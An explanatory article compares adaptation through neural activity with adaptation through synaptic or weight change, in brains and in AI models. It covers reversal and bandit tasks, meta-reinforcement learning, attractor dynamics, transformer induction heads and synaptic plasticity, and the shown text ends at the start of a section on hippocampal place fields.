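# In-context learning and weight change as two ways of adapting to a changing environment, in brains and in AI

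## What are the two ways of adapting to a changing world?

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. In a brain, the units are neurons and the connections are synapses; in an artificial network, both are numbers in a computer. When the environment changes and old behaviour stops working, either kind of network can adapt in two ways. The momentary activity of its units can hold a record of recent events and change its behaviour while the connection strengths stay the same, or the connections themselves can change. AI researchers call the first in-context learning and the second in-weights learning. The corresponding terms in neuroscience are neural dynamics and synaptic plasticity.

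Developers usually train a large language model once, on a huge body of data, and then deploy it with fixed connections, as Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) point out in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*. Unless somebody retrains it, the deployed model can adapt only through changes in its activity. An animal's synapses, by contrast, keep changing throughout its life.

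### Environments that change

In a non-stationary environment, the rules, rewards or statistics change over time, often without a signal. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from three small tasks that imitate such an environment.

In a reversal task, the better of two options becomes the worse one without warning. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) had monkeys choose between an option that was rewarded 70% of the time and one that was rewarded 30% of the time. The two chances swapped at a random trial near the middle of an 80-trial block. Since even the better option goes unrewarded 30% of the time, one missing reward is weak evidence of a reversal, and the monkey has to add up evidence over several trials. In other versions of the task, the chances change repeatedly. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*,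 Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) had mice lick left or right for water and changed the reward chances every 60 to 80 trials.

In a drifting bandit (the name comes from slot machines), the payoff of each option changes gradually, so there is no such moment of reversal. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, analysed the choices of 862 people over 150 trials. Each person chose among four options worth 1 to 100 points, whose values drifted independently, so the payoff of one gave no information about the others. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* describes a two-option version, in which people drew from two face-down decks of aces and twos whose proportions changed. People could find out what a deck was currently worth only by drawing from it, so a player who never tried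 the apparently worse deck would miss any improvement in it.

A rule shift changes which feature of the situation matters. A rat that has learned to press whichever lever is under a light might find that the light no longer matters and only the left lever gives a reward. Experimenters train the animal on one rule until it performs well, then change the rule and leave it to work out the new one. Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues (2010), in *Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of rats in a task of this sort. A bandit task is easier in one respect, because only the rewards change, which leaves fewer possibilities to search.

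It also matters whether old conditions come back. *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems* (Pisupati and Niv, 2022) gives the example of a shopper looking for cookies. If the shop keeps moving the cookies and never puts them back, the shopper can forget where they used to be. If the shop has moved them only during building work, a shopper who remembers the old aisle can go straight back to it when the work ends. Drifting bandits are mostly like the first case, and tasks with repeated reversals are like the second. In a reversal task the same two arrangements alternate, so a learner that overwrites its old estimate has to relearn it each time.

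### Weights and activity

A weight is the strength of a connection between two units, which in a brain is the strength of a synapse. Training an artificial network means setting its weights, usually by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this up to billions of times. The activity state is the momentary firing or activation of the units, and it changes with every input. In a recurrent network, whose units feed back onto one another, the state left over from one trial affects the computation on the next, so it can accumulate information about earlier trials. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, instead keeps a pair of vectors for each earlier item in its input, a "key" that later computations use to find the item and a "value" that holds its content.

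In-context learning is adaptation from examples or feedback in the current input while the weights stay fixed. In the standard demonstration, a model receives several inputs with their correct outputs, from a task that was not in its training, and must then give the output for a new input. Durstewitz and colleagues remark that "learning" may be a confusing word for this, because the model is not retrained. Models can also adapt in context from rewards instead of worked examples. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer on many navigation tasks and then tested it in new environments without changing its weights. On a five-by-five grid, it performed close to optimally after encountering the reward once.

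Earlier training on many tasks changed the network's weights in a way that let it later adapt through its activity alone. Researchers call the slow training the outer loop and the quick adaptation within a task the inner loop. When rewards drive the adaptation, they call the whole process meta-reinforcement learning.

Continual learning is in-weights learning from a stream of changing tasks or data. Its best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new ones. The biological counterpart of in-weights learning is synaptic plasticity, in which activity changes the strength or number of synapses.

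The match between the AI terms and the brain terms is useful but loose. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within hundreds of milliseconds and recover within minutes, while longer-lasting changes set in within minutes and persist for hours, days or more. Durstewitz and colleagues stress that much of this plasticity is local, needing no error signal for the whole network, and that it never stops, so a brain has no separate phases of training and deployment. Gradient descent on a large model is a single, slow procedure by comparison. A synapse that strengthens for half a minute and then returns to its old value has by definition undergone a weight change, but it does a job that an AI engineer would expect the context to do.

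The state of a recurrent network is a fairly good match for persistent firing in a population of neurons, but a transformer's stored context is not. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (2026) notes that nobody has found an addressable memory like a computer's RAM in the brain, and likens key-value storage to a theory of the hippocampus in which sparse hippocampal "keys" retrieve patterns spread across the neocortex. Fang and Rajan likewise treat the context as a model of episodic memory, the recall of particular past events. But the hippocampus seems able to form such memories by changing synapses. Behavioural time scale plasticity, a recently identified form of plasticity there, sets in within seconds and needs only one or a few exposures to leave a lasting memory. So a transformer's stored context, though it counts as activity, may have its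 closest biological counterpart in synaptic weights. This is not settled, because circuits linking cortex and thalamus may also support key-value retrieval, and there cortical activity would hold the short-term trace.

### Where, how and how fast

Discussions of the two routes often confuse three separate questions: where the memory is stored (in activity or in weights), what algorithm updates it, and how fast it changes. A small calculation shows why an animal that adapts within a few trials need not be storing the memory in activity, and why one that behaves as though it were inferring a hidden rule need not be doing something like in-context learning.

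Consider two learners facing a reversal task. A value learner keeps one number, Q, for each option, its estimate of that option's reward. After each choice it updates the number for the chosen option by

Q ← Q + a(r − Q),

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, and the learning rate a sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose that Q stands at 0.8 for the option the learner has been choosing and 0.2 for the other, and that a run of non-rewards begins. After n of them the chosen option's value is 0.8(1 − a)ⁿ. It drops below 0.2 after 14 trials if a = 0.1, and after 4 if a = 0.3.

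An inference learner carries a different number: the probability b that the chosen option has become the poor one. It has a model of the task built in, with two possible rules, a reward chance of 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the rule, and a chance h of 1/70 that the rule switches before any given trial. That switch chance roughly matches the blocks of 60 to 80 trials in the mouse task of Hattori and colleagues. Before each trial the learner allows for a switch, which turns b into

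b′ = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)h.

If no reward then comes, Bayes' rule gives

b = 0.8b′ / (0.8b′ + 0.2(1 − b′)).

*Impulsivity Relates to Multi-Trial Choice Strategy in Probabilistic Reversal Learning* describes the same kind of update for a task in which one of two boxes is currently correct. The numbers below start from certainty that no reversal has happened.

| Non-rewards in a row | Q of chosen option, a = 0.1 | Q of chosen option, a = 0.3 | Probability of a reversal, b |
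|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The inference learner assigns a reversal a probability above one half after three non-rewards. The number is still three when the formula uses the 2% chance of a switch per trial from the mouse experiment that *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* analyses, where the reward chances were 0.8 and 0.2.

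An experimenter could hardly detect the difference between three trials and four in noisy behaviour, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways. When the value learner leaves the old option, its estimate for the new one is still 0.2 because it has not sampled that option, and it has to build the estimate up reward by reward. The inference learner's estimate for the new option has already been rising, since evidence against one option is evidence for the other. A higher learning rate also makes the value learner's estimates noisier and its forgetting faster. On an option rewarded with a constant probability of 0.8, its estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.17 at a = 0.3, against 0.09 at a = 0.1. After ten further updates, an outcome keeps 35% of its original influence at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. Pisupati and Niv make the general point that in standard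 reinforcement learning, fast learning implies fast forgetting. The inference learner escapes this trade-off only because the possible rules are built into it, and in a drifting bandit its model would be wrong.

The value learner has to carry two numbers from trial to trial, and the inference learner one. A network can hold a number either as a level of activity or as the strength of a connection, and the calculation doesn't specify which.

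For value learning, Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Brain mechanism of foraging*, built both versions. In one circuit, the value of each option is a position along a line attractor, a continuous line of stable activity states. The reward prediction error moves the activity along this line, and the synapses never change. In the other circuit, the value is stored in the recurrent synapses, which change when the neurons on both sides are active and a global prediction-error signal arrives. Trial by trial, both circuits follow an update very close to the Q formula above, and simplified versions of both fitted the choices of real mice about as well as standard behavioural models do. The study favours the synaptic version because it tolerates perturbation better, not because of the choices it makes.

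Inference can also work through changes in either activity or synaptic weights, though the evidence for the synaptic version is less direct. Kim and colleagues trained 40 recurrent networks to imitate the choices of a Bayesian model on a reversal task. In the trained networks, activity along one direction tracked the probability of a reversal, generally rising after a missing reward and falling after a reward. Iigaya (2016), in *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses*, modelled synapses that change their own rate of plasticity, guided by a system that detects surprise. The model performed as well as a Bayes-optimal one. Its synapses do not implement Bayes' rule, and it is a simulation, so it shows only that weight changes can support adaptation this good.

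A large language model can do something like the Q update in context, although value learning is usually associated with weight change. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave simple reinforcement tasks to Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict the next token of text. They found signals in its internal activations that closely match temporal-difference errors, which are reward prediction errors that also account for expected future reward. Intervening on these signals confirmed that they help compute the values.

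Speed is also a poor guide to whether an adaptation is stored in activity or in synapses. The units in Kim and colleagues' networks have an intrinsic time scale of 20 milliseconds, and a trial lasts 500 milliseconds, yet the networks hold evidence over many trials because training has arranged the connections so that activity sustains itself. Behavioural time scale plasticity, meanwhile, changes synapses within seconds, which can be fast enough to affect the next trial.

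Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, trained mice on levers that gave rewards 70% and 10% of the time. About four trials after a reversal, the mice chose the newly better lever more often than chance. Either a fast value learner or an inference learner might switch this quickly, so the team looked at finer patterns, such as how choices and outcomes over the past three trials affected the chance of switching levers. The inference model fitted these patterns better. *Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference* reports that Bayesian models also fit people's behaviour better than value-learning models.

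Those two results should not be taken as a general rule about which algorithm brains use. In Eckstein and colleagues' drifting bandit task, the best value-learning model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, where guessing would get 25%. A recurrent network with unrestricted memory predicted 68.3%. Allowing the value learner any update formula raised its score only to 60.8%, so it was limited by its memory rather than its update formula. Some data also fit several models. Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, described the same mouse choices with equivalent theoretical, algorithmic and descriptive models. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* reproduces mouse behaviour in a reversal task with a controller that has only four internal states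 and keeps no running value. Even a perfect fit to behaviour would identify the algorithm but not where the memory is stored, which requires an experiment that interferes directly with plasticity or activity.

### One switch or many

The same task can resemble in-context learning or continual learning, depending on how much of it one observes. After a single rule switch, an animal has to infer which choices are now rewarded from a short sequence of choices and outcomes, much like a language model given a few examples of an unfamiliar task. Over a hundred switches spread across several weeks, the animal meets a series of new rules, and old ones sometimes return, but it is never told which rule is in force. This is close to one of the harder continual-learning benchmarks, in which the system gets no label for the current task.

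In AI, in-context learning and weight change are different mechanisms, because an engineer decides whether the weights may change. Durstewitz and colleagues argue that the distinction is not clear in animals, which may adapt through either mechanism or a mixture of both. Much depends on whether the animal has met the rule before. If it has, it may only need to recall the rule; if not, it may have to learn it from scratch. The trials can look identical in both cases.

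The worked example suggests one way the two kinds of adaptation might work together. The inference learner knew from the start that there are two rules, how reliably each one leads to reward, and how often they swap. A real animal has to learn these facts over many reversals and remember them from one day to the next, which synapses are well suited to do. Once it has learned them, it can handle the next reversal by updating a single probability, which neural activity can do.

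Hattori and colleagues' results in mice are consistent with this account. The mice became better at following reversals over weeks of training. Blocking one form of synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value, slowed that improvement but had no detectable effect on trial-by-trial adjustments in expert mice. The block did not affect every form of plasticity, so short-lived synaptic changes could still have contributed to those quick adjustments.

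## How can a network learn a new rule while its weights stay fixed?

The usual method for meta-reinforcement learning is to train a network slowly on many tasks so that it can then adapt through its activity. Two groups published this method separately in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, had a recurrent network acquire a learning algorithm from experience instead of using one designed by people. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, called the same approach deep meta-reinforcement learning. They credit an earlier version to Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), who trained a recurrent network on a series of related problems and gave it the right answer to each question one step late. After enough training, the network improved at new problems even with its weights held constant.

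### An outer loop and an inner loop

The simplest experiment in the 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues uses a bandit with two options. It runs as follows.

1. A program draws a new problem at random, for instance reward chances of 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right, and resets the network's activity.
2. On each of 100 trials, the network receives its last choice and the reward that followed. Its activity changes, and it chooses again.
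3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have earned more reward, and the program draws the next problem.
4. After 20,000 problems, the experimenters freeze the weights and test the network on 300 new ones.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and step 3 is the outer loop. The better option varies between problems, so a fixed preference for left or right would bring no more reward than choosing at random. Training can raise the reward only by finding weights that make the network's activity keep track of how much reward each option has given so far. To do this, the network must receive the rewards as inputs. When the team removed those inputs and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance on every bandit.

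It also matters when the network's activity is reset. Duan and colleagues trained networks on tasks that last several episodes, such as repeated runs through one maze. They carried the activity over from one run to the next, cleared it only when the maze changed, and scored the network on its total reward over all the runs. Under that score, a slow first run is worthwhile if it reveals the way to the target. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that follows the method up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, points out that the network therefore learns to balance exploring and exploiting without anyone specifying the balance.

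The resulting algorithms are good. On bandits with 10 options and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected an average of 83.5 rewards, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal when the game never ends. With 50 options and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The team then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's score. So a network of this kind could carry out a good enough algorithm in its activity, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

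The inner algorithm can differ greatly from the one that trained it. Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments gave the network eleven options and only five trials. One option gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, but the amount revealed which option gave 5. The informative option yields 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the other ten yields 1.4, so a learner that always maximizes its expected immediate reward would never try it. The trained network chose the informative option first and the best one on the remaining four trials, for an average total of 20.55. On bandits whose reward chances changed during the episode, a trained network also raised its effective learning rate when the changes came quickly, and it outperformed a value learner with the best fixed learning rate.

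Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues applied this idea to the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). In the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which changes synapses so that rewarded actions become more likely. Yet neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent choices, rewards and values in their firing, which suggests a second learning system there. They proposed that the first system trains the second. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses of a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex and the regions it connects with, and that network then learns quickly through its activity.

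One simulated network was trained with a learning rate of 0.00005, which set how fast its weights changed. With its weights then frozen, it adapted to a bandit task, a repeated choice between options with uncertain rewards, at effective learning rates orders of magnitude higher. These rates rose in volatile periods, as people's do. The network also reproduced a result that Harlow obtained with monkeys in 1949. The monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and got a new pair every six trials. After long practice, they needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object to choose. The network learned to do the same, though only 14 of 50 training runs achieved maximal performance.

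These simulations reproduce broad qualitative effects, so they show that the arrangement could work but not whether brains use it. The most direct test so far is the experiment in which Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity in mice. The theory also changes how we should interpret some dopamine experiments. In one variant, the 2018 team gave the network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. Artificially raising or lowering that signal shifted the network's choices even though its weights were frozen, much as stimulating or blocking dopamine shifts rats' choices. So when stimulating an animal's dopamine neurons changes its preferences, its synapses have not necessarily changed.

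The inner loop can make progress even without new experience. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained networks of 100 units to find a hidden reward in small mazes. At each step, a network could either move or use its own predictions to simulate a sequence of up to eight moves and receive the result as an extra input. The simulation changes the network's activity, and through it the next move, while the weights stay fixed. The trained networks ran simulations on about 30% of steps, and more often in the situations where people paused longer to think.

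### Holding a value between trials

For any of this to work, the activity has to keep a number from one trial to the next, and the activity of a single neuron fades within a fraction of a second. Line attractors are the best-studied solution. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with only two units, each of which inhibits the other. With an adjustable inhibition strength w and a time constant τ, the equations are

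τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w x₂]₊

τ dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w x₁]₊

where the brackets turn negative values into zero. If w is exactly 1, the activity is at rest wherever x₁ and x₂ add up to 1. The pair (0.7, 0.3) stays where it is, and so does (0.6, 0.4). The difference d = x₁ − x₂ could stand for how much better left is than right. A reward on the left would push d up a little, and d would then keep its new value until the next reward arrived.

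The trouble starts when w is slightly off. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

τ dd/dt = −(1 − w) d,

so d decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). Take τ = 100 milliseconds and w = 0.99, which is a leak of 0.01. The memory then has a time constant of 10 seconds, and after a wait of 5 seconds e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of the value survives. A difference of 0.40 has shrunk to 0.24. An error in the other direction, with w = 1.01, makes the difference grow to 0.66 over the same wait, and it goes on growing until one unit falls silent.

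| Leak (1 − w) | Time constant of the memory | Share left after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 s | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 10 s | 61% |
| 0.002 | 50 s | 90% |
| 0.001 | 100 s | 95% |

If an animal's trials come five seconds apart, a circuit with a leak of 0.01 loses 39% of its old evidence per trial, while a value learner with a learning rate of 0.1 loses only 10%. To retain evidence as well as the value learner, the circuit needs connection strengths that are accurate to within about 0.2%.

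Neuroscientists ran into this problem in the circuit that keeps the eyes pointing in a chosen direction. Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues (2002), in *Model for a robust neural integrator*, use the same relation, feedback time constant divided by mistuning. They note that even the slowest known synaptic currents, at about 100 milliseconds, would require the feedback to be tuned with an accuracy better than 1%, and that no known mechanism clearly provides this. Their alternative stores the value as the number of active units, where each unit is either on or off and needs a strong input to switch. In simulation, changing the strength of the shared feedback by 8% in either direction caused no drift. However, the memory moves in steps and does not respond to inputs too weak to switch a unit.

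The brain may also continually correct its tuning. Drugs that weaken synaptic feedback make the eye circuit leaky, according to *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021). Experimenters can shift the tuning by moving the visual surroundings so that the eyes seem to drift, which shows that the circuit uses visual error to adjust itself. A lasting activity-based memory may therefore depend on continual small weight changes to stay accurate.

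Ságodi and colleagues give another reason not to worry too much about small errors in the weights. They use a theorem from dynamical systems to show that such an error destroys the line of resting points but leaves a slow channel close to where the line was. Activity still falls quickly into the channel and then drifts along it. If the drift takes 1,000 seconds and the animal has to remember for only 20, the drift would barely affect the memory. Trained networks do learn such channels. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), networks in which pooled activity scales down each unit's response learned to remember a location, and nearly all the points on their slow channel were close to neutral. The result held across network sizes and random starting weights.

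Recordings from monkeys support the line attractor for only part of each trial. Kim and colleagues recorded 573 to 1,023 prefrontal neurons at a time during the reversal task. Around the start of a trial, the activity that tracks the probability of a reversal was nearly constant, as a line attractor predicts. Once the two options appeared, it changed rapidly, and small deviations grew instead of dying away. But its value at the start still predicted the rest of its path with an average error of 13% of the path's amplitude, so the information about the probability of a reversal was preserved.

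### Delays and sudden switches

A value learner in the brain would need little more than a line attractor. Switching rules requires a more abrupt change, because the network has to keep following one policy through a few missing rewards and then abandon it. In dynamical systems theory, such a jump is called a bifurcation, a change in the number or kind of resting states as some quantity passes a threshold.

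Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *A ghost mechanism*, study the simplest case. Near a slow point, the activity of a large network moves along a single direction κ according to

dκ/dt = r + κ².

When r is negative, there are two resting points, a stable one at −√|r| and an unstable one at +√|r|. They merge at r = 0 and vanish when r becomes positive. If r is only slightly positive, activity still slows down near κ = 0, where its speed is only r. This slow region is called a ghost attractor. Activity that starts at 0 takes π/(2√r) time units to leave it. If one time unit is 100 milliseconds, this takes 1.6 seconds for r = 0.01 and 16 seconds for r = 0.0001. A ghost attractor can therefore produce a delay far longer than the time constant of any unit in the network.

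The network's inputs help to set r, as its weights do, so a change in input can take the network across a bifurcation while its weights stay fixed. Suppose r is −0.01, so the activity rests at −0.1. An input that adds 0.02 raises r to +0.01. Both resting points disappear and the activity rises slowly, reaching +0.1 after about 1.6 seconds. If the input stops before then, the activity returns to −0.1. If the input lasts longer, the activity does not return, and in a full network it would move to another attractor, such as one that produces the opposite choice.

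Larger models behave in similar ways. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a network that judges one of two inputs, depending on a context signal. As the relevant input changes, some resting points appear or vanish, but the two that represent the final choices stay in place. A slow channel carries the activity to one of them. *Input-driven circuit reconfiguration in critical recurrent neural networks* (Magnasco, 2024) describes a network in which inputs alone open and close the pathways that signals take through a single layer.

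*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) describes the model that most closely matches a reversal task. The model combines neurons with astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell. Each pairing of a choice with an outcome has its own attractor. After a reward, the activity settles in a region that produces the same choice again. When no reward comes, it moves toward a region that produces a different choice. In the paper's illustrated example, the model repeats the old choice three times before switching, and the number of repeats depends on how unpredictable the rewards are. A Bayesian learner would delay switching in much the same way, but this model's delay comes from the distance that the activity has to travel.

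Durstewitz and colleagues suggest that bifurcations explain the sudden jumps in behaviour and neural activity that accompany rule shifts in animals. In recordings they describe from the rat anterior cingulate cortex, activity slows markedly as the animal reaches a decision point, which is consistent with a chain of ghosts. *Biological computations* (2024) reports that activity follows such chains reproducibly even under strong noise. This evidence doesn't show whether the brain's weights stay fixed during a rule shift, because, as Durstewitz and colleagues point out, a brief strengthening of synapses could push a circuit across the same threshold and cause the same abrupt jump.

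Ghosts also help explain why training in the outer loop can be so erratic. In Dinc and colleagues' analysis, a network that has to learn a long delay often makes no visible progress, then improves suddenly when a ghost forms. Longer delays require smaller learning rates. Too large a step can put the network in a region where its output is confidently wrong and small changes to the weights make almost no difference, which leaves gradient descent with almost no gradient to use. Making the output less confident helped, as did letting training adjust the connections in more independent directions.

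### Looking up the answer in the context

In a standard transformer, every earlier item stays available in the context, so the network does not need to maintain a value in this way. Suppose the context pairs made-up words with numbers, "dax 3, wug 5, blick 7", and then ends with "dax". The network should continue with 3, and it can do so with a small circuit that researchers at Anthropic named an induction head, which works in two steps.

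In an early layer, the position that holds each number picks up a copy of the word just before it. The position of the 3 then holds "3, preceded by dax". Without this binding step, nothing at that position would link the 3 to dax. In a later layer, the final "dax" produces a query for positions preceded by dax. This query matches the key stored with the 3, and the circuit copies the 3 to the output. The weights contain only the procedure for binding and matching, so the same frozen weights work for any pairs of words and numbers.

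The search divides attention among all stored positions. Each one gets a score s for how well its key fits the query, and its share of the attention is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all positions. If the right position scores 5 and the two others score 0, the right one gets about 99% of the attention. If a thousand others score 0, its share drops to about 13%. The right position therefore has to outscore the others by more in a long context than in a short one to get the same share.

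In a changing environment, the context may pair dax first with 3 and later with 8. Both positions then match equally well, and a plain induction head would divide its attention between the old rule and the new one, so the network also has to favour recent matches. If the score falls by 0.105 for every trial further back, the attention falls by 10% per trial, since e^(−0.105) is about 0.9. For an option chosen on every trial, the attention-weighted average of a long run of rewards then equals the estimate Q of a value learner with a learning rate of 0.1. A transformer could thus behave exactly like that value learner without keeping a running estimate, because it can recompute the average from the record each time.

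It is uncertain whether large models do anything so tidy. Durstewitz and colleagues consider the mechanisms of in-context learning poorly understood. Some researchers interpret it as gradient descent carried out in the activations. Durstewitz and colleagues think retrieval of similar examples, much like recall from an associative memory, is a more mundane explanation and closer to biology.

On long sequences, a recurrent network needs less memory and computation than a transformer but keeps less detail. It has a fixed number of units (48 in Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments), so it must summarise its experience as it goes, and whatever the summary leaves out is lost. A transformer keeps the details of everything in its context, so it can go back to an early observation that turns out to matter only later. But its memory grows with every item, and it has to compare each new item with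 all the earlier ones, which comes to about 500,000 comparisons for a sequence of 1,000 items and about 50 million for 10,000. Durstewitz and colleagues argue that attractors could replace a long context window with far fewer resources. This seems plausible for a reversal task, where one or two numbers are enough, but less so for a task in which almost any detail might later become important. In both kinds of network, the adaptation disappears when the activity is reset or the context is cleared, unless something stores it elsewhere.

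### What the training has to cover

The inner loop relies on regularities the outer loop has met, which makes it fast but also means it can fail. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) claims rapid learning only for new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2016 by training agents on five kinds of two-option bandit and testing them on all five. In four kinds, the options were linked because their reward chances added up to 1, so evidence against one option was evidence for the other. In the fifth kind, the chances were independent. Agents trained on linked options did better on linked options than agents trained on independent ones, but their training hurt their performance on independent options.

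A learning rule that is ideal in one environment can fail in another. Suppose a learner is ideal for a world in which one option always pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Each reward triples the odds that the chosen option is the good one, and each missing reward divides them by three. If the same learner, unchanged, faces options that pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, rewards outnumber misses on both, so either can look like the good one. A learner that picks whichever option has the better odds, and breaks ties at random, settles permanently on the worse option about one time in six. More experience does not help, because the learner cannot represent the possibility that both options are good.

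Training doesn't have to include the exact task, though. Agents trained on easy or medium linked bandits also did well on hard ones, with reward chances of 0.4 and 0.6, and on linked bandits with any pair of chances. Agents trained only on the hard ones generalised poorly. Jensen and colleagues trained their maze networks on 8 million episodes drawn from 270 million possible mazes and goals. The networks came close to optimal performance in newly drawn mazes, although they had met at most 3% of the possibilities. Similarly, Fang and Rajan's 2025 transformer needed only one encounter with the reward to adapt to a new environment.

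All of those tests stayed within the family of tasks used in training. Durstewitz and colleagues (2025) conclude that in-context learning remains limited by the training distribution and seems to rely more on recombining functions learned in training than on acquiring new ones. The disagreement is partly about what should count as new. A rat that has followed a light and must now always press the left lever may be combining familiar elements, and changes in activity alone might be enough for that. Learning a relation that no combination of familiar elements can express would be a harder test.

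The question is even harder to answer for large language models, because we rarely know enough about their training text to tell whether a task was in it. Llama 3 70B's success at simple reward tasks is evidence that very broad training can prepare a network for tasks that nobody deliberately trained it to do. It doesn't show that the model invented a new way of learning, because text contains many accounts of people trying things and changing their minds, which the model could have learned from.

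Broad coverage also takes a lot of training. The people in Jensen and colleagues' study could solve the maze task immediately after reading the instructions, whereas the networks needed millions of episodes. The comparison is a little unfair because the networks started from random weights, while the people had spent years finding their way around other places.

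## How do synapses change when an animal learns, and how fast?

A synapse can keep its new strength long after the activity that changed it has ended. The best-studied example is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in strength that follows a brief period of intense activity. Long-term depression (LTD) is the matching decrease. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term potentiation*, trace the discovery of LTP to two papers on rabbits from 1973 and note that in rats it can last a year or more. NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, are essential for starting LTP but play no part in maintaining it. Only maintaining LTP depends on making new proteins, so a synapse can change strength well before the change becomes permanent.

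In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse typically strengthens if its input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. This favours connections that could have helped cause the firing. The input and the firing have to occur within tens of milliseconds of each other, and experimenters usually repeat the pairing dozens of times.

Lasting changes also alter a synapse's structure. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bulbs on the branches of the receiving neuron, and a spine with more receptors has a larger head. Durstewitz and colleagues note that new synapses can form, and old ones disappear, within minutes to hours of a learning experience. Abraham and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice learned to balance on a rotating rod. Synapses became denser between neurons in two motor areas that were active during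 learning, but only in the mice that mastered the task.

Much of the evidence on LTP comes from artificial stimulation. *Contributions of site- and sex-specific LTPs to everyday memory* (2024) argues that many of these protocols do not resemble anything that happens during learning, and that nobody knows whether the potentiation in most experiments lasts. Timing is also a difficulty, because a mouse that licks left may get its water a second later, long after a plasticity window of tens of milliseconds has ended.

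### Bridging the delay before a reward

STDP is an example of Hebbian plasticity, in which a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Three-factor rules add a signal that can come later, such as a burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, set out the general form, which in simplified notation is

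de/dt = ηxy − e/τ

dw/dt = eM.

Here x is the activity of the input neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a learning rate. Joint activity of the two neurons raises the eligibility trace e, a chemical mark at the synapse that fades with time constant τ. The weight w changes only if the third factor M arrives before the mark has faded.

Suppose that joint activity raises e to 0.5 and that τ is 2 seconds. One second later, the animal receives a reward of 1, having expected 0.4. By then e has decayed to 0.30. If M is a brief pulse whose total size equals the reward prediction error, 0.6, the weight rises by 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the reward had come after four seconds, the weight would have risen by only 0.04. If the animal had noticed after one second that no reward was coming, M would have been −0.4 and the weight would have fallen by 0.12.

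If the weight stores the expected reward, it moves from 0.40 to 0.58 in the first case. This is the value learner's update, Q ← Q + a(r − Q), where a equals the remaining trace and need not be small. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues' synaptic circuit model of foraging mice works in much the same way.

Dopamine neurons send their signal to large parts of the brain at once, so the trace has to determine which synapses change. Direct evidence for traces that last seconds is fairly recent. In their review, Gerstner and colleagues cited experiments in the striatum, cortex and hippocampus, nearly all from the previous few years.

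### A new place field in one lap

The clearest case of fast weight change comes from the hippocampus. Many neurons in its CA1 region are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location, called the cell's place field. Each place cell receives input from neurons in the neighbouring CA3 region that also have place fields.

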